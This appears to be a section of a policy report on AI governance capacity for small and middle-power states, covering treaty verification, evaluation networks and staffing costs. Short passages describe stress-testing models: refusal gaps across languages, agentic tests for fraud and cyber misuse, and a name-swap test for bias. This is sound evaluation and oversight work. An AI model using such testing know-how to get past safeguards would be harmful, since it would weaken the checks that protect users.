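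The report helps treaty drafters least with their most important question, which is what works. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence of how well they work. It also could not determine how far AI helps people outside governments to create biological weapons. The panel has no laboratory and cannot make a company hand over data. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not advise on the understanding about human control that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

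Small states could get more from the panel by asking it better questions. The panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states, and its next annual report will inform the UN's Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A group of countries could ask how quickly a cap on training compute would loosen, or which tests an outside evaluator can run without a company's help. Cuba, Lesotho and Micronesia learned useful details by questioning the ozone treaty's technology panel in much the same way.

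The panel has only four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Nothing suggests that they influenced its findings, but losing one or two of them could slow its work.

### What the institutes' network offers

Government AI institutes set up a network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, India and all of Latin America are outside it, and Kenya is the only African member. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus on measurement reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

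Members have tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya took part. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes another exercise led by the same three countries, which examined fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information in AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks).

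Language testing is a good way for a country with few engineers to contribute. The UN panel found that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that their safeguards may not fit local habits. An English-speaking tester in London might not think to check for a scam that uses East African mobile money. American companies need this local knowledge to sell their models in Kenya, so Kenya has something to trade for access.

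Even a small test needs enough questions to be convincing. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 75 of 100 in a local language. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25, so the difference is probably real. If the testers had found the same gap with only 20 questions in each language, the interval would run from about −8 to 38, and a company could reasonably say that the test had shown nothing.

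The network completed its first guide to good testing in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It advises them to:

1. decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure;
2. choose tests that measure it, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data;
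3. try different prompts, because a badly chosen one can hide what a model can do;
4. compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

A newcomer could follow much of this with free software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, which comes with many tests already installed. But the guide does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results, so a government could not learn from it how to build Britain's Zero Energy network or decide what 12 successes out of 12 mean for a treaty. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents.

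*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI, summarises separate advice that the members published alongside the guide. France's network recommends that evaluators with little time or money first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with something simple. That is sensible advice for a team of two. Canada's institute wants evaluators to explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. There are good reasons to withhold it, but a state outside the network would still have to trust the testers on the most dangerous abilities.

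The network is also political. NIST (2026), which houses the American centre, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The guide's methods may be sound, but a country that adopts them should know that the guide builds on an earlier NIST document, so the American centre supplied much of the starting text.

Shared sources can answer a delegate's general questions much better than specific ones.

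| A delegate's question | Best shared source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks do experts take seriously? | *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel | Recent and unpublished evidence |
| How should we run an existing test? | The network's guide | Help with interpreting the result |
| Are models less safe in our language? | The network's joint test | Languages it did not cover |
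| Could this company's new model attack our banks? | None | Access to the model and a suitable test |
| Does this clause favour the country that drafted it? | None | A technical adviser who has read the draft |

### Who offers training, and why?

A government could also accept help training its own specialists. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) compares what the main powers have offered. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building. China has since held workshops in Shanghai and Beijing for participants from more than 40 countries, and its new AI cooperation organisation promises more training.

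Okolo thinks these offers give China influence over standards and future markets. They might also come with a model of government that puts data under ministries' control and allows little independent auditing. Okolo presents this as a risk, not as something the workshops have already caused. Okolo also acknowledges that the offers appeal to poorer countries because China provides predictable funding and attaches fewer political conditions.

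The United States has done less and asks for more in return. The Trump administration closed USAID, which ran many American digital programmes abroad. Okolo wrote in January 2026 that AI Connect, a State Department training programme, had held no events since November 2024. The administration wants other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models, and Okolo says it has put exports ahead of training. In one deal, it offered up to $150 million to expand medical deliveries across Africa by the American company Zipline if African governments signed contracts worth $400 million.

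UN agencies run AI governance projects in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI. The UN has an interest in building states' capacity, since its own talks will matter more if more delegations can take part. But it depends on donors, and the countries with the most money and chips may prefer to make their own deals.

Most of these programmes teach people to build or use AI, which may help a country's farmers and hospitals but not necessarily its diplomats. Okolo recommends that the United States also pay to train local auditors and regulators. A government choosing a course could ask whether its officials will learn to test the sponsor's own models. If not, they may get better at using a foreign product without learning how to question its maker's claims.

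Taking courses from both powers would let officials compare what they hear. Malaysia, for example, has expressed interest in working with both. Working with both may become riskier if Washington sends its draft letter warning partners against joining conflicting initiatives.

### Can middle powers influence advanced AI?

Richer countries could do more than borrow expertise. Some writers think middle powers can gain influence over advanced AI by working together or by offering a service that the United States and China need, but Anton Leicht thinks such efforts are a waste of time.

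Chatham House suggests that countries which can't build much alone should share computing power, coordinate their rules and bargain as a group. A company or superpower would then find it harder to isolate one member. But the EU's members still rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and leading models, even though they have pooled more than any other group. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries, might find it easier to agree.

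Chatham House also describes a strategy in which a country commits itself to one superpower in return for access and investment. It advises such a country to specify in writing when its partner may suspend access, and to keep enough technical staff at home to evaluate foreign systems. Even a government that chooses dependence therefore needs some experts of its own to tell whether its partner is keeping the bargain.

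Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, goes further and argues that AI's opacity shifts power towards whoever runs audits and certification. Engineers often can't explain why an AI model gives a particular answer, even with full access to it, and companies and governments also keep secrets. Drug regulators faced a similar problem with medicines whose workings nobody fully understood, and approved them by relying on trials and monitoring after sale. If the United States and China can't verify each other's promises, a capable state with ties to both could do it for them. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and also describes how such states delay commitments or align with one power only on some subjects.

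If the United States and China agreed to cap training compute but refused to admit each other's inspectors, auditors from Singapore could visit data centres in both countries and report only whether each side had kept to the cap. This would work only if both governments wanted an agreement and trusted Singapore with their secrets. Singapore would also need some of the few people who can read training logs, because a report from auditors who can't check the evidence would be worthless. Tran's argument is therefore plausible for the three countries in the study, but it offers little to a state with no institute.

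Australia is a test case for this idea. *AI needs trust*, an article published on 28 September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, proposed that the Australian government fund research on verifying AI agreements. Australia has no frontier AI company, so its inspectors would have no domestic company to protect and little use for a rival's secrets. It also has relevant experience, since it hosts 21 of the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country, and has an office that oversees its nuclear and chemical weapons obligations.

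Under the proposal, that office and Australia's AI Safety Institute would plan the research together and open it to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Neither body has a mandate to verify AI agreements. Australia has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, where researchers could test power monitoring under real conditions. The government could support voluntary trials and build measuring equipment into new sites.

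The Lowy Institute acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it imagines Australia contributing to a multilateral body rather than acting as sole referee. Its comparison with the test ban is less careful, because it credits Australia with having "rescued" the treaty in 1996, which took diplomacy more than verification research. Norway's small seismic array is a better precedent for that research.

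If Australia published its methods and data, as Finland did with its Blue Books on chemical analysis, countries with no verification experts would also benefit. Their delegates could cite a trial at a working data centre when a counterpart claimed that nobody could check compliance with a clause. Research would be much less useful to them if operators kept the results secret.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* against trying to steer American and Chinese AI development from outside. One way to try is through market rules such as the EU's AI Act, but Leicht expects that a company seriously burdened by such a rule would ask the US government to help it resist. These rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and AI is now too prominent for that. International agreements also face opposition from major powers, and the UN has little power over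 an issue when one of them objects.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a foreign idea, and voters in middle powers may resent using scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Leicht wants these countries to prepare for what AI will do to them, for example by defending themselves against criminals who use AI and planning for the possibility that income moves from their workers to American companies they can't tax. If this made them stronger, they might later gain some say over how others develop AI.

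The European experience only partly supports Leicht's argument. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 to test, but the Commission has yet to show that it can force a company to comply when Washington sides with the company.

Leicht's argument is weaker against the Australian proposal, which would help two powers verify a deal they want rather than impose one on them. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China will want an agreement that needs verification. They have agreed to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which suggests some interest, but neither has accepted inspections. Australia would be betting that they eventually will. It might not lose much if it were wrong, since engineers who can measure activity in a data centre could also help to protect one.

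In practice, the two sides would hire many of the same people. A government that followed Leicht would still need testers to tell it which attacks to expect on its banks and power stations. It would assign them to national defence instead of treaty work, but they could do some of both.

### Who is left out?

The dispute over middle powers is of little use to most poorer countries, which have neither a chip industry to bargain with nor an institute that others might trust as an inspector. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, called for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries".

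In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha argues that when Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026, it also decided who would have time to prepare. Countries without access had less warning to defend their banks and power grids. They also had no part in deciding what counted as harm or how much risk was acceptable, although their weaker public institutions might leave them more exposed. Seats on a UN panel don't fully address this complaint, because the panel reviews evidence after others have produced it.

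Nugraha proposes a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", named after the countries that avoided both blocs in the Cold War. Its members would bargain together, compare weaknesses in sectors such as finance and telecommunications, and run a shared early-warning system.

The early-warning system is the most practical part because it would not need an AI company's permission. If criminals used AI to break into a bank in Jakarta, Indonesian officials could describe the method to their counterparts in Nairobi the same day. Each country would need someone who could understand the warning and act on it, but would not need a laboratory. However, the network could send a warning only after someone had suffered the first attack. Governments with pre-release access can look for the danger before the model is on sale, so a southern network would still do better if at least one member had that access and was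 free to share its findings.

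## What would enough capacity consist of, and what would it cost?

A government needs at least one person who can understand a warning about a new AI attack, and several more to negotiate a treaty. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated what such people cost by pricing the US centre at NIST task by task. Its budget is a poor guide for other countries because the centre has to monitor most of the world's leading AI companies. Under the same cost assumptions, a team that could advise a mid-sized country's negotiators would cost about $6.4 million a year.

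### How the American estimate works

IFP estimated the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also priced two larger versions. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. An equipped centre would cost $84 million and could carry out every relevant task in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

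To get these figures, IFP estimated how many people each task would need, after talking to staff at evaluation organisations and looking at Britain's institute. It priced each post at about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil service scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other running costs.

| Task in the equipped version | Cost a year | Posts this would pay for at $350,000 |
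|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 149 |

IFP added one support post for every six to ten technical ones, then 10% for other overheads. It then added 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and 8% for computing power. Applying these rules to $52 million gives between $74 million and $79 million, which leaves $5 million to $10 million of the $84 million unexplained.

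A centre that wanted to keep up would have to go on paying most of the engineers who built its first tests to build new ones. IFP assumes these engineers could later move to other work, because tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". That looks too optimistic, since Britain's Zero Energy network needed a harder successor almost at once.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of public spending as Britain gives its own. That comparison is not very useful, because a good test costs about as much to build in a small country as in a large one, which makes testing more expensive for small countries relative to their budgets.

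A second estimate suggests secure computing could cost more than IFP allows for. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A government needs such facilities to hold an unreleased model's weights, but not to test the model through the company's own service.

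### What Congress has provided

The president's budget request for 2027 included $27 million for the centre, close to the cost of IFP's limited version, but officials had prepared the request before the release of Mythos. In April, House members asked for full funding for NIST's AI work. Their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI the previous year, so the centre's $10 million was less than a fifth of that amount.

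In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. The bill is called the AI Security and Innovation Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

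It had not done so by early December. A stopgap law signed on 2 September holds agencies at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill for the Commerce Department on 12 November. Three weeks later, Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

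The centre may have less money than when IFP studied it, because the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years and a new financial year began in October. Without a new loan or unspent money, the centre would be running on $10 million a year instead of $15 million. More money would not solve all its problems. For example, ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent head.

### A team for a mid-sized country

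Suppose a country with no leading AI company wants twelve specialists and two support staff. IFP's rules give this budget:

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14 × $350,000 | $4.90 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.49 million |
| Contracts | 10% of $5.39 million | $0.54 million |
| Computing power | 8% of $5.39 million | $0.43 million |
| Total | | $6.36 million |

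Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. At an illustrative exchange rate of 65 US cents, that is US$4.9 million a year, about three-quarters of the example's cost. It would pay for 10 or 11 people at American rates, and probably more at Australian ones. But the institute also has to advise on AI at home, so only some of its staff could work on negotiations.

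A country that paid its staff half as much would still spend about $3.7 million, because it would pay the same prices as everyone else for rented chips and foreign contractors.

The twelve could include four model testers, two engineers who have trained large models, two security specialists, a statistician, an electrical engineer, an analyst of the chip trade and a lawyer with technical training. Most of them would be useful in negotiating the proposed cap of 10^26 operations. The statistician could use public benchmark scores to show how quickly the cap would loosen, and the lawyer could draft a review clause. The two training engineers would catch a wrong utilisation figure and insist on specifying which stages of training count.

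The team could not find out how many operations a company had really used. Its computing budget would cover about 216,000 chip-hours at $2 each, enough for roughly 3 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation, or about 1/320 of the cap. The engineers could learn a lot from training small models, but they could not repeat a company's largest run to check its figures.

The team could not police the agreement either. Keeping one inspector at a data centre day and night takes about five people, allowing for days off, so two sites would occupy ten of the team's twelve members. A treaty that required permanent inspectors would need a shared inspectorate to employ them.

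Building a test as hard as Zero Energy would also strain the budget. If four testers worked on it for five months, their posts alone would cost about $580,000. The finished test would be of little use on an unreleased model unless the company agreed to supply the model. According to IFP, even CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### Hiring and pay

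Borrowing staff is the quickest way to start. An American law lets universities and some other organisations lend people to federal agencies, and agencies can also lend staff to each other without charge. IFP regards both as stopgaps that could not sustain even the limited centre. Borrowed specialists eventually return to their employers, often just as they have learned how the government works, and those employers may have their own interest in the talks.

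Permanent staff can leave suddenly too. Reuters reported that three of the US centre's senior officials were expected to leave in October. A team of twelve specialists would lose a quarter of its expertise if three left together. A small government could protect itself by making sure at least two people understand each essential subject, and by borrowing staff only for skills it needs briefly.

Salary rules may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of salaries. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would have to earn more than the ordinary US government maximum, which agencies can arrange through special hiring powers. If the two engineers in the example each cost twice as much as any other employee, the annual total would rise by only about $0.9 million, to $7.3 million. But a finance ministry may refuse to make exceptions for fear of setting a precedent, or allow too few to make much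 difference. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the US centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, but also withdrew that amendment because nobody knew the right number.

Paying a few people more can also cause resentment among colleagues who do similar work. Time-limited contracts for specified skills would be easier to defend than a permanently higher pay scale, though they would increase staff turnover.

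### Security clearance and conflicts of interest

A specialist without a security clearance may be unable to read the evidence that matters most, especially now that American agencies measure models' cyber abilities in secret. Clearing people takes time, and a candidate who can get a job at an AI company may not wait. In September 2026, CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it tried to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before. It was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

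A government can reduce the delay from security clearances by letting new staff begin with public models and draft texts, which need no clearance. It should also decide early whether foreigners can join the team. A ban would exclude many of the people who have trained large models, but an ally may refuse to share secret results with a team that includes foreigners.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because most of these people have worked for AI companies and may own shares in them. Rules like those of the ozone treaty's technology panel, which can exclude a member from work affected by a conflict, could leave a small team unable to do its job. If both training engineers came from OpenAI and had to withdraw from talks with OpenAI, nobody would be left to check its claims about training. The government would do better to hire them from different companies and ask them to sell their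 shares, or give up control of them, before they start.

Outside money creates a similar problem for the institution as a whole. The EPIC Act, an American proposal, would set up a foundation to let industry and philanthropists support NIST's work, including large fellowship programmes. IFP recommends it as a way to attract talent. It could do so, but a company would then help pay for the careers of people who test its models. It would be safer for companies to contribute to a common pool, with no say over who receives a fellowship, than to fund schemes under their own names.

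### A seat on the delegation

A specialist who stays in the office can only send advice, which the negotiators then have to understand and remember. Britain had a technical adviser on its delegation to the chemical weapons talks. No such adviser appears in the public record of the US–China talks of 2026. A technical adviser could have explained how each of Bessent's three versions of the understanding on military AI would apply to a particular weapon.

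Specialists can also do harm in negotiations. A delegation that treats its scientists as advocates, as both sides did at Geneva in 1958, may stop hearing unwelcome advice from them. An engineer may also casually agree that a test is "feasible", and the other side may record this as a concession. Clear instructions can prevent that. The specialist should see the delegation's private limits, know which technical points are open for discussion, and have the right to send the minister written objections.

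### What to buy in

The example team's contract budget of about $540,000 is suited to skills the team needs only occasionally. It could pay for chip-market data, an electrical engineer to measure a data centre, or a security firm to help build one test, as SpecterOps did for Britain. The team should define the question and judge the answer itself. An agency without staff who can evaluate contractors' proposals cannot easily tell whether it is buying good advice, and Congress's auditor found a shortage of such staff in the US government.

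A government could also put its whole team outside the civil service, where it might be able to pay more. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research centre, arguing that no existing federal institution combines the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. Finland did something similar on a smaller scale when its foreign ministry funded a university institute for chemical weapons analysis. Such a body could lose touch with the diplomats or lose its funding, as Norway's seismologists did when American priorities changed in 1976. A multi-year contract that required it to brief the foreign ministry would reduce both risks.

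### Can AI systems stand in for the experts?

AI systems can now do some of this work. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Britain's Zero Energy network, and the example team's computing budget would pay for more than 2,500 such runs. A small delegation could also use a model to calculate how long 10,000 chips would take to reach a compute cap, compare two drafts overnight, or look for ways around a clause.

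Success at hacking is only indirect evidence that a model would advise negotiators well. A model attacking a network gets feedback on each step, so it can correct its mistakes. Bad advice on a treaty clause may go unnoticed until a party exploits the wording years later. An official without technical training may also be unable to tell a sound answer from a plausible one, so a delegation would still need someone who could notice, for example, that a model had used the wrong kind of utilisation figure for a company's chips.

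A model is also limited to the information it has access to. It could estimate a company's training compute from public information, but it couldn't provide what the company had told METR in confidence.

Most delegations would have to use a model from the United States or China, the two countries they are most likely to be negotiating with. If officials typed their fallback position into an American company's service, they would be relying on that company's privacy promises while negotiating over its business. They could give the model published texts and withhold their negotiating instructions, but its advice would then be less useful.

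The US government could also take the model away, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that safeguards were good enough to give companies and agencies access to Mythos again (Zimmermann (2026), *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Foreign users had no say in these decisions. If treaty talks had been under way, a foreign delegation relying on Mythos could have lost access to it while the American delegation regained it.

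Bias would be harder to notice than an outage. A model might treat its maker's preferred definition as the neutral one without anyone intending it. A delegation could check by giving the model pairs of clauses that are identical except that the countries' names are swapped, and counting how often it preferred the version that favoured its maker's country. It would need many pairs, because an unbiased model would favour that country in at least 12 of 20 pairs about a quarter of the time by chance, but in at least 120 of 200 pairs only about three times in a thousand. Even if the test found no bias, it would not rule out a subtler kind, such as never suggesting an option that the maker dislikes.

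Running an open-weight model on the government's own computers solves the problems of privacy and sudden suspension. Eight rented chips would cost about $140,000 a year at $2 an hour each, although the largest models need more chips. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and less capable than the leading closed ones. A delegation could put the same question to an American and a Chinese model and have a specialist examine every disagreement. It should be more careful when the models agree, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same public text.

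If models did the routine calculations and first drafts, a government might manage with four specialists and one assistant instead of fourteen people. By IFP's rules, this team would cost about $2.3 million a year. The specialists would have to be unusually good, because they would spend much of their time finding errors in work that looked finished.
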